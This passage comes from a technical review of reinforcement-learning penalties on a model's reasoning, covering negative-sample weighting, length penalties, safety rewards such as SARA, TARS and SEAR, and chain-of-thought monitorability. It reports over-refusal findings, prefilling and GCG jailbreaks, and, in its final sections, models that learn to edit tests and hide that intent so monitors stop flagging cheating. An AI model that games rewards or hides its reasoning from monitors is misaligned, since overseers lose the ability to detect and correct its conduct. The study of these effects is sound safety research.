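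where η is the learning rate. Under GRPO, C is zero, so attempts that the model did not happen to make get no direct push in either direction. Suppose one attempt in four is right, with advantages of +1.73 and three times −0.58. Dividing the positive advantage by ten makes C about −1.56, and every unsampled attempt then gains in proportion to its probability. That includes right solutions the model has yet to write, but also wrong ones.

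Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the positive advantages shrunk tenfold, which gave higher Pass@k than GRPO on all three test sets. At Pass@256, the resulting model matched the untrained model, while GRPO fell below it on two of the three sets. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten made entropy collapse. The main finding of Zhu and colleagues therefore held up with the same model and a similar weighting, though in a different training setup.

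The benefit came with a risk of collapse late in training, which Yu and colleagues attribute to overconfident wrong attempts displacing right ones. The last column of the token table shows a small version of this. Encouraging high entropy was not a substitute, because it lowered performance and made the model repeat itself. A possible reason, based on Zhu and colleagues' derivation, is that an entropy bonus lowers the probability of tokens because they are likely and raises that of implausible ones, whereas a penalty on a likely mistake gives implausible tokens very little extra probability.

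Tang and colleagues got less encouraging results with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, penalties alone only matched DAPO at Pass@32. On a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate R1's reasoning), using only penalties or only rewards damaged performance. On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone brought no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters, as probability kept moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. With rewards alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working them out.

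Their best ratio of positive to negative weight was 0.5, which makes the penalty relatively much weaker than the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE. They tried ratios from 0.2 to 5 on one model, so they didn't test 0.1 and can't rule it out, but the difference suggests that the right setting varies.

*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with Weighted-REINFORCE by average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

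| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | Weighted-REINFORCE (%) | ResRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

Weighted-REINFORCE scored clearly higher than the other methods on two models and one point below the best method on the third. These gaps may overstate its advantage, because some of the comparison runs look poorly tuned. For example, DAPO, which is meant to improve on GRPO, reached only 45.8% on the largest model, barely above the model's score before training.

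Lin and colleagues object to heavy penalties because right and wrong attempts share much of their text, so penalising a wrong attempt also lowers the probability of tokens used in right attempts. ResRL compares the model's internal representation of each token in a wrong attempt with those of tokens in right attempts, and weakens the penalty where they are similar. This resembles using document overlap to avoid penalising search steps that are probably sound.

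Because the gradient contains the factor 1 − π_y, a penalty hardly affects tokens that the model chose with high probability. If the probability was 0.999, a penalty of 1 lowers the token's logit by only 0.001. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because wrong attempts also contain ordinary grammar and common phrases that training should leave alone. But *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes it as a defect, because attempts at questions the model never solves often consist of confident mistakes, which a uniform penalty hardly changes.

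At the other extreme, 1 − π_y is close to 1 for a token that is already very unlikely, so the push does not weaken as the token's probability falls. *RIFT* (2026) proves that putting a negative weight on a log-probability gives an objective with no lower limit. Training can always lower the objective by pushing the probability closer to zero, and this may damage useful knowledge. The problem should matter most when training reuses a stored set of bad examples, because in reinforcement learning the model writes new attempts and seldom samples a token that it has already made very unlikely.

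The quality of the wrong attempts matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that simple ways of using wrong attempts often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that generating plausible wrong solutions with subtle errors gave better results.

The loss of variety may also have less to do with the sign of the reward than with when training stops. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the drop in Pass@k at high k to continued training on problems the model has already solved. The two explanations are compatible, since a model trained on penalties alone stops being updated on a problem once it no longer gets it wrong.

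### From whole attempts to single steps

None of these results comes from penalising individual steps. The softmax arithmetic still applies to step penalties, because it depends only on a token's advantage, not its source. The measured effects on variety may differ, however, because a penalty on one step applies to far fewer tokens and usually depends on a less reliable judge. Zhu and colleagues leave open how their method would behave with scores for intermediate steps.

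A penalty that begins at the first error should do less damage than a penalty on the whole attempt to text that right and wrong attempts share. But a process reward model might give low scores to steps mainly because they are unusual. Penalising those steps would lower the probability of tokens that were already unlikely, which can mathematically narrow the model's choices.

Penalties on wrong attempts also affect length. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on penalties wrote longer and longer responses, while those trained only on rewards wrote shorter ones. Developers who want short reasoning have to encourage it separately.

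### Penalising steps that add little

Giving every step the same penalty can make a model answer too soon, as the early-stopping example showed. Three recent methods are designed to penalize unnecessary steps more than useful ones.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure a reasoning step's usefulness by how much it raises the model's confidence in the right answer. Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step k, it computes ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the known right answer. The gain from a step is g_k = ℓ_k − ℓ_{k−1}.

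The target length is the median length of the right attempts at the same question, so harder questions get more room. An attempt of length L that exceeds the target gets a total penalty of

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

and each step bears a share of it that shrinks as its gain grows:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}}, \qquad r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k$$

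λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ sets how sharply it favours useful steps. Δ_k is a reward for raising confidence above its previous peak, and is zero otherwise.

Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens, a correct attempt takes 6,000, and λ is 1, so the penalty P is 0.5. The attempt has three steps. The first raises the log-probability by 1, and the other two leave it unchanged. If τ is 1, the first step is penalized by 0.08 and each of the others by 0.21, which makes their step rewards 0.92, −0.21 and −0.21. Dividing the same text into more steps would not change the total penalty, because the shares always add up to 1.

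SWAP gives a positive reward for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and it counts the step rewards only when the answer is right. Its negative step scores penalize waste rather than errors.

Li and colleagues compared several versions on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
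|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Answer reward, length penalty on whole attempts | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Answer and step rewards, no length penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7 | 2,930 |
| The same, with the penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| The same, with the penalty spread by gain (SWAP) | 46.5 | 4,367 |

SWAP cut length by 56% and raised accuracy by about 4 points. Most of the accuracy gain occurred without a length penalty, so the penalty mainly removed another third of the tokens without lowering accuracy. The fixed penalty per step saved the most tokens but lowered accuracy by 3 points. On the 2024 AIME contest, accuracy fell from 32.5% without a penalty to 25.2% with the fixed one, as one would expect if models stop too soon on hard problems.

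The results were similar on larger models. A 7-billion-parameter model used half as many tokens and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%, although its score on programming problems fell by 0.6 points. On Qwen3-14B, token use fell by 48% and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.6%. GRPO without any length penalty reached 77.4% on that model, so nearly all of the gain came from ordinary training.

The confidence measure seems to pick out useful steps. When the researchers deleted a late step from a correct attempt and let the model continue, accuracy fell by 11.6 points for a high-gain step, 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-gain step. But giving the step rewards too much weight hurt accuracy, especially on hard contests, and treating each sentence as a step lowered accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 86.5% to 79.3%.

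### Sparing the essential steps

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies useful steps from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention has many parallel parts, called heads, and a few of them concentrate on the steps needed for the final solution while the model writes it. The best head gave more attention to an essential step than to a redundant one from the same attempt in 95% or 96% of cases. Three other language models had labeled the steps as essential or redundant, and the comparison used only fairly easy questions and labels on which all three agreed.

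ATTNPO starts from a reward that is zero for a wrong answer and higher for a short right answer than for a long one, so a long right answer can get a negative advantage. The method sets that negative advantage to zero on essential steps and keeps it on redundant ones. When a right answer has a positive advantage, the method reduces it on redundant steps. It does not adjust the advantages of wrong answers, because it is hard to tell which of their steps were necessary.

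On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's token count fell from 8,005 to 3,114, or 61%, while its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model's token count fell 55%, and its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.1%. Applying the same length-adjusted reward evenly to all steps gave 62.2% accuracy with 4,046 tokens on the smaller model and 73.7% with 4,233 on the larger. Compared with that, treating steps differently reduced token counts by a further 23% and 31% but lowered accuracy by about half a point.

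Nie and colleagues also added the two adjustments one at a time. Reducing the reward for redundant steps accounted for nearly all of the extra shortening. Exempting essential steps from the penalty then improved accuracy and left the length almost unchanged. The trained model matched or beat the original at nearly every value of k up to 128 on two AIME contests, so in this case much shorter reasoning did not noticeably reduce the variety of attempts.

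### Scoring steps as moves in an optimisation

*Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning as a search that should climb steadily towards the right answer. Its method, RePro, tracks the same kind of confidence measure as SWAP and combines two scores. The first reflects how far confidence has risen since the start. The second reflects how steadily it rose, and is the share of pairs of points in which the later point has the higher confidence. Four points make six pairs, so if one pair is out of order, the steadiness score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

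A step's reward is the change in the combined score, so a step that lowers the score gets a negative reward. Before normalisation, the rewards in an attempt add up to the final score, which cannot exceed 1. To save computing time, RePro scores only ten segments of each attempt, choosing those the model was least certain how to begin.

In the paper's example, a logarithm problem, most of the steps with negative rewards express doubt or repeat a check. One that begins "Wait, that can't be" gets −0.113. But the lowest reward, −0.217, is for a step in which the model proposes rewriting the equations with natural logarithms, a reasonable thing to try. In another penalised step, the model notes that trial and error isn't working and suggests a new approach. Rewards based on immediate progress can therefore penalise a change of plan as if it were wasted effort.

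Adding RePro to GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.3 points. The paper's graphs also show shorter reasoning and less backtracking, but its main text gives no figure for the tokens saved. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model look better, with gains over GRPO on all seven benchmarks, but they contain errors or at least oddities. The score on one programming benchmark is 65.4% in one table and 55.4% in another for what appears to be the same setting, and two training methods have identical scores on all seven benchmarks.

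SWAP and ATTNPO are therefore better evidence that a model can halve its reasoning without losing accuracy, at least when it starts out as wordy as these distilled models. Accuracy and token counts don't show whether a person can still follow the shortened reasoning, and at least one length penalty has made a model's reasoning unreadable.

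## Experiments on penalising unsafe reasoning

The penalties described so far applied to steps that were wrong or wasteful. Penalising unsafe steps requires a separate judge that checks the reasoning for danger, and researchers disagree about whether training should use one.

One reason to score unsafe reasoning is that a model's answer can look safer than the reasoning before it. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to five models and judged the safety of each response's reasoning and answer separately. They counted the reasoning as safe if at least one sentence identified the harm and steered away from it, or if a safety classifier approved the reasoning as a whole. On a set of 313 requests, the verdicts on reasoning and answer differed in 26% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter model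 distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and in none from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

*Chain of Risk* calls a response with unsafe reasoning and a safe answer a leak, and one with safe reasoning and an unsafe answer an escape. In 100 responses from the 14-billion-parameter model, the automatic judges found 13 leaks and five escapes. Human raters disagreed with three of those 18 labels.

A leak does harm if anyone can read the reasoning, because the dangerous details come before the refusal. A leak can also mean that the refusal is fragile. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the reasoning and the model continues it. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the attack cut the share of reasoning that recognised the harm from 91% to 53%, and the share of safe answers from 99% to 88%. On Google's Gemma 4, recognition fell just as far, but 97% of the answers were still safe.

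An agent's steps also need judging because a harmful tool call does its damage before the agent gives an answer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) therefore shows its judge the whole attempt, including the tool calls, so an unsafe action can lower the score even if the final answer looks acceptable.

The main argument against penalising unsafe reasoning is that a model may need to think a dangerous possibility through. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, compare this to mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong line of reasoning, notice the mistake and recover. A model that avoids every dangerous interpretation may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Judges are also less reliable on reasoning than on answers, as the tests in *TRACE* showed. And a penalty might teach a model to hide its unsafe plans instead of dropping them.

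### Scoring the reasoning together with the answer

Zhou and colleagues propose a method called SARA, which scores a response to a harmful request as

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{cot}}\,R_{\text{SA}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{ans}}, \qquad R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

R_cot and R_ans are the scores, from 0 to 1, that a safety model gives the reasoning and the answer. N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k* is the number of sentences before the first one in which the model being trained recognises the danger and turns away from it. If there is no such sentence, R_SA is zero. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how fully the model answers.

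Suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences, the sixth recognises the danger, and R_cot is 0.8. Then R_SA is 0.75 and the reasoning contributes 0.3. The table shows a group of four attempts, where a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0.

| Reasoning | Answer | SARA reward | SARA advantage | Advantage with answer reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger | Safe | 0.8 | +1.37 | +1 |
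| Never recognises it | Safe | 0.5 | +0.34 | +1 |
| Recognises the danger | Unsafe | 0.3 | −0.34 | −1 |
| Never recognises it | Unsafe | 0 | −1.37 | −1 |

Training on this group would still make the second attempt more likely, including its unsafe reasoning. If the other three attempts had all been like the first, the second would have had an advantage of −1.73. Because the method gives the whole attempt one advantage, training would then make both the unsafe reasoning and the safe refusal at the end less likely.

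A model can raise R_SA by padding its reasoning. If the model recognises the danger in the fourth sentence, R_SA is 0.63 when the reasoning has eight sentences and 0.90 when it has thirty.

Zhou and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, half of them with misleading prefilled reasoning. They compared SARA with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the answer, using the same requests for both. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

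| Measure (%) | Untrained | Answer reward only (RECAP) | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognises harm, prefilling attack | 53.4 | 57.8 | 75.1 |
| Safe answers, prefilling attack | 87.9 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| Reasoning recognises harm, ordinary requests | 56.6 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Safe answers, ordinary requests | 79.8 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| Safe answers, unfamiliar attack on the reasoning | 16.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
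| Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | 67.6 | 67.0 | 91.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 85.4 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| General knowledge | 61.0 | 62.3 | 61.7 |

Rewarding the reasoning made the model recognise harm more often, mostly under the prefilling attack, but did not make its answers safer. They were slightly less safe than with RECAP on the first two tests, and about half the unfamiliar attacks still succeeded under both methods. The same judge model assessed recognition in training and testing, which could have inflated the gain, but two judges not used in training found gains of 15 and 18 points under prefilling, close to the original 17.

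The prefilled training examples affected the results on ordinary requests. Without these examples, SARA's reasoning recognised harm in 89.0% of those cases, compared with 75.2% for RECAP.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, also score reasoning and answer together, for models that read images as well as text. The reasoning must label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and a program checks these labels against a reference:

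$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \times \big(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}\big)$$

R_tag and R_behaviour are both zero if the model labels the combination wrongly. If that label is right, R_tag is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is correct, and R_behaviour is 1 if the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. A model that correctly refuses but labels the combination wrongly scores zero, just as it would if it had complied.

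These labels describe only the request. The method therefore rewards the model for recognising danger, but it does not penalise unsafe content in the reasoning, such as dangerous instructions, as long as the labels and the behaviour are right.

The researchers trained on about 3,000 pairs of images and instructions. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the average safety score on three sets of attacks rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100. Needless refusals fell from 21% to 20%, and the average score for general ability rose from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training the same model to imitate written safety reasoning raised needless refusals to 64% and cut the general ability score to 52.0%.

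Rewarding only the labels or only the behaviour gave lower safety scores than rewarding both. But the behaviour score also requires a correct label, so no run in the study rewarded the answer alone.

A simpler option is to have one reward model score the reasoning and answer as a single text. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 46.3% to 49.5%, and its score on one safety benchmark rose from 0.37 to 0.78. Its score on a second benchmark, which counts refusals of risky requests as safe, rose from 0.26 to 0.66. The tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't rule out that the model learned to refuse too often.

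Jia and colleagues also measured the models' entropy, or uncertainty, at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning often changes direction. They had the trained and untrained models follow the same reasoning text. Training cut the entropy at these words from 0.24 to 0.09 on harmful requests, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on contest mathematics. The model seems to have stopped exploring alternatives on harmful requests, which Kim and Kumar would count as a loss, while still exploring them in mathematics.

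Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that giving the whole response one score encourages reward hacking. They separately score assessing the danger in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. The algorithm still receives only the weighted sum of these scores, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) scores the model's internal activity during the reasoning, because safe wording alone may be superficial.

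### Scoring only the answer

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, leave the content of the reasoning unscored. Their method, TARS, uses the highest harmfulness score h that a moderation tool gives the answer, from 0 to 1. The safety reward for a harmful request is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h < 0.1 \\ 1-h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

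For harmless requests, a preference model scores how well the answer does the task. The total is zero if the markers around the reasoning are missing or out of order.

In early runs, the researchers trained only on harmful requests. The reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became very short, because a bare refusal earns the full reward on every such request. The model then refused harmless requests as well. Adding harmless requests to the training data, including some that sound dangerous, prevented this. A larger share of harmful requests made the model safer and made it refuse more often.

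The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data mixtures that were 10% to 90% harmful. Across these, TARS balanced safety and helpfulness better than imitating R1's reasoning or training with the same rewards but no reasoning. The TARS-trained model also adjusted the length of its reasoning, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for expert advice.

Training still affects reasoning that is not scored. Dangerous reasoning becomes more likely when a safe answer follows it and the group contains worse attempts.

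The GCG attack searches for a string of text that makes the model begin with a harmful reply. In some cases, the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then closed the reasoning and wrote a safe answer. Kim and colleagues graded only the text after the closing marker, so they counted these cases as successful defences, even though anyone who could read the whole response would see the harmful answer.

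### Rewarding unsafe exploration

Kim and Kumar went further with a method called SEAR, which rewards a model for harmful reasoning on harmful requests. If M is the highest harmfulness score from the same moderation tool, the reasoning z and the answer y earn

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

The cap at 0.3 removes the reward for making the reasoning more harmful than that. The model is meant to explore the dangerous interpretation, then return to safe reasoning and refuse only when it needs to.

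The first version added the reward for the answer to the reward for the reasoning. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. This may be because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward within a group. If all the answers in a group score 1 and the reasoning scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, the whole attempts get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

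The second version skipped attempts whose answers already had the top safety score. This had the opposite effect, making the reasoning less harmful. In the starting model, safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together, so training for safe answers made the reasoning safer as well.

The final version gives the reasoning and the answer separate baselines and applies each advantage only to its own tokens. It also skips any attempt whose answer has an advantage of zero, so training no longer pushes the reasoning towards harm when all the answers in a group are equally safe.

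In the paper's example, the model reasons about how to blackmail someone, notes that this is illegal, goes back to planning the threats and finally gives a safe refusal. A developer who shows the reasoning to users could hardly accept such reasoning, regardless of its effect on the answers.

Kim and Kumar combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests into one score, where 1 is perfect. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 with SEAR, 0.910 with the two rewards added together and 0.892 with an answer reward alone. The score is a quadratic mean, which favours uneven results. A model with 1.0 on one measure and 0.8 on the other gets 0.906, while a model with 0.9 on both gets 0.900.

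### What zero means after subtracting a baseline

SARA, SafeGRPO, TARS and SEAR never give a reward below zero. They withhold reward, and GRPO's baseline can then turn a zero into a penalty. The methods discourage different kinds of reasoning. SARA discourages reasoning that misses the danger or recognises it late, TARS discourages whatever reasoning came before an unsafe answer, and SEAR discourages reasoning that stays harmless. For example, if three attempts at a harmful request score 0.3 for their reasoning and the fourth scores 0, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73 unless the method skips it, even though it may be the only attempt with nothing dangerous in it.

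The baseline can also remove a penalty when the model needs it most, because, as with wrong answers, a group whose attempts all score the same teaches it nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that half of the groups of eight responses they examined were entirely unsafe. If a model responds safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

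$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each response has a 5% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one of eight is safe is 34%. On difficult harmful requests, the model kept giving unsafe responses, which became more varied during training. The paper attributes the increased variety to the entropy bonus, which continues to act when the safety reward does not favour any response over another.

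Chen and colleagues address this by also training the model to imitate a written safe response, much as ANCHOR adds a worked solution to each group. Graded scores such as SARA's are another remedy, since attempts with equally unsafe answers can still score differently on their reasoning. But training then makes the best of those attempts more likely, including its unsafe answer.

Scores below zero do appear in other safety schemes, though often for something other than danger. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), an unsafe answer scores 0, while each fault in the format, such as a badly formed tool call, costs 0.4. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the safety score runs from 0 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 2, and only a length penalty can take the total below zero:

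$$p_{\text{len}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

where L is the number of tokens in a turn. At 2,400 tokens the penalty is 5, which cancels full marks for safety and format.

*REFLECTOR* (2026) penalises unsafe behaviour directly. It rewards a model that reflects on its reasoning and then refuses safely, and penalises one that reflects and still gives harmful output. If a response without reflection gets zero reward, a model that is going to comply with a harmful request anyway scores higher by not reflecting, and the warning in its reasoning disappears.

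### Needless refusals and general ability

The results do not show which of the three designs works best, because the studies used different models, attacks and tests of refusal. The comparisons within each study against an answer reward are more useful. SARA raised the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the 8-billion-parameter model answered from 67.0% to 91.2%, but on the 14-billion-parameter model the share fell from 99.6% to 96.8%. SEAR also did better than an answer-only reward, though only on one size of model.

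Both methods reportedly reduced needless refusals, which is odd because SARA rewards a model for recognising danger early and SEAR rewards it for exploring danger. Separate feedback on the reasoning may help regardless of which behaviour it encourages, or the improvements may come from details of the training. A study that applied both rewards to the same model could distinguish between these explanations.

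Refusals probably depend more on the rewards for harmless requests than on whether the reasoning is scored, a view supported by the collapse of the early TARS runs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of plain GRPO varied widely between models. On an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, it cut harmful responses on one benchmark from 52% to 19%, but needless refusals rose from 0.4% to 25.6% and average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.7% to 63.3%. On Qwen3-8B, needless refusals rose only from 0.4% to 2.0%, and reasoning accuracy improved.

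The full method uses different rewards for harmful and harmless requests, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour only on harmless ones. On the distilled model, it brought needless refusals back to 0.4% and reasoning accuracy back to 67.9%.

Sun and colleagues protect reasoning ability by changing the update itself. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the training losses for safety and for ordinary reasoning problems. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

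$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if g_s is (1, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (1, 0). The guarantee is only approximate and holds for small updates. It covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training data. If the two gradients conflict severely, little of the safety gradient remains after the correction.

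### Does safe-looking reasoning lead to safe answers?

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they judged both the reasoning and the answer in each response and trained models with the reward for each part alone. When they rewarded only early recognition of danger, the model recognised harm in its reasoning in 71.4% of ordinary cases, and 87.4% of its answers were safe. When they rewarded only the answer, the model recognised harm at almost the same rate, 71.0%, but 98.8% of its answers were safe. Recognition of danger in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the answer will be safe.

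Training on the safety of the reasoning as a whole did better. Without any reward for the answer, the model gave safe answers to 97.4% of ordinary harmful requests and 99.4% under the prefilling attack. In this model, safer reasoning seems to have made the answers safer too.

Their measure of agreement between reasoning and answer needs careful interpretation. It counts reasoning full of dangerous instructions as safe if the reasoning contains one sentence acknowledging the harm and rejecting it. SEAR's blackmail example would count as safe under that rule. The measure also counts a response as consistent when its reasoning and answer are both unsafe.

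Kim and Kumar tested the link between reasoning and answers by replacing the opening of each model's reasoning with several harmful sentences from another model, then scoring the safety of the answer from 0 to 1. On one set of harmful requests, SEAR scored 0.901, the answer-only version 0.869 and the much larger Qwen3-32B 0.752. On a second set, the scores were 0.815, 0.769 and 0.659. SEAR's answers therefore depended less on unsafe reasoning, as its training encouraged. This would make it hard for a monitor to predict an unsafe answer from unsafe reasoning.

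This experiment shows what happens after unsafe reasoning, but not whether a model can write safe reasoning and then act unsafely. During training, Rong and colleagues reward agreement between the safety labels and the behaviour, but their safety tests judge only the response. Kim and colleagues report GCG cases that show a disconnect between reasoning and behaviour, but they do not measure how often safe reasoning precedes harm.

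All four main studies test written answers. Zhou and colleagues say their work does not cover tool use or deception over a long task. In those settings, a model could learn to leave a harmful plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out, and rewarding safe-looking reasoning would then encourage the concealment.

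## Experiments on whether penalised reasoning still shows what the model is doing

Developers check chains of thought partly to catch misconduct that the answer alone does not reveal. They usually do this with a monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how well the monitor can tell from the reasoning what the first model is doing.

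Penalising a model's reasoning can make the model harder to monitor, because the penalty depends only on the text of the reasoning. The answer reward strengthens whatever computation inside the network produces a high-scoring answer, whether or not the text describes it.

Suppose that in the program-repair example, the model earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests, even if it has edited the test file, and a judge subtracts 0.5 when its reasoning mentions editing the file.

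| Attempt | Answer reward | Penalty | Return | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests, and the reasoning mentions it | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Edits the tests, and the reasoning does not mention it | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Repairs the program | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Tries to repair the program and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

The penalty makes the first attempt less likely, as the developer wanted. But training favours the second and third attempts equally, so the outcome depends on how often the model produces each. On a hard problem, real repairs are rare, so unmentioned edits would probably increase more.

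OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that strong penalties on reasoning could lead a model to hide its intent. Yan and Hewitt (2026) cite this finding in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* as evidence that such penalties can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Not every penalty on reasoning carries this risk. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, propose a way to predict which ones do. They split the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought:

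$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{cot}}$$

The two parts of the reward are aligned if the reasoning that earns a high R_cot also describes the work that earns a high R_out. For example, a penalty for the line 5x = 6x + 14 is aligned with the answer reward, because correct algebra avoids the penalty and helps earn the reward. They are orthogonal if they are unrelated, as with a small reward for numbering the lines. They are in conflict if the text that earns a high R_cot cannot describe the computation that earns a high R_out. For example, a penalty for mentioning a shortcut conflicts with an answer reward that the model can still earn by taking the shortcut.

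Aligned rewards are predicted to improve monitorability, orthogonal rewards to leave it unchanged, and in-conflict rewards to reduce it. In the training experiments, in-conflict rewards did reduce monitorability. They were also harder to optimise, so a model does not always learn to satisfy both rewards.

The class depends on both rewards, so a developer can change the class without changing the penalty. For example, if the model can no longer edit the tests, a penalty for planning to edit them is no longer in conflict with the answer reward.

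By this test, most penalties for erroneous steps are aligned. Penalties for wasted steps are less clearly aligned. RePro, for example, gave negative rewards to steps that expressed doubt or proposed a new approach. If a model needs to reconsider to reach the right answer, such a penalty discourages it from writing down reasoning that the answer reward still encourages.

### Penalising reasoning that reveals a shortcut

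Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran experiments that fit the in-conflict class closely. They built three tasks with a flaw in the answer reward:

- In the programming task, the model saw two tests and earned the reward for passing them. A third, hidden test checked whether the program worked in general.
- In the mathematics task, the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number.
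- In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean and earned the reward if the result compiled, even if it no longer meant the same thing.

The monitor read the question and the reasoning but not the answer. In some runs, the model received an extra reward when the monitor judged that it was not cheating. This works like a penalty for reasoning that looks like cheating, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward.

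In all three tasks, adding the extra reward to the answer reward made the monitor less accurate. The models still learned to cheat, but more slowly. In one mathematics example, the reasoning leads towards an answer of 1/2, but the model submits −50, and the monitor classifies the attempt as genuine.

In the programming runs, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then cheating returned, with reasoning that the monitor no longer flagged. A developer might therefore stop too early and think that the penalty had worked.

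Anwar and colleagues got mixed results in the mathematics task when they replaced the first monitor with a Llama model and told it exactly which flaw to look for. They also tuned its instructions, which cut its false alarms on ordinary reasoning from 53.1% to 13.4%. In two of three runs, cheating stayed low and the trained model gave many more right answers than with the flawed answer reward alone. In the third, the model cheated on nearly every attempt and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. These results fit the finding that in-conflict rewards are hard to optimise, since a model that has not found a way to satisfy both rewards may solve the problems honestly instead. But the three runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer could not have predicted which outcome a run would have.

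These tasks made it easy for the models to discover how to cheat. The instructions for the mathematics task hinted that negative answers earned more, and the researchers had first trained the programming model on examples of cheating. The results therefore show what happens to reasoning once a model cheats, but give little evidence of how often models would start cheating.

A separate language model rated the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (how fully it contains the work needed to reach the answer). Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case. The table shows the coverage scores.

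| Reward in training | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
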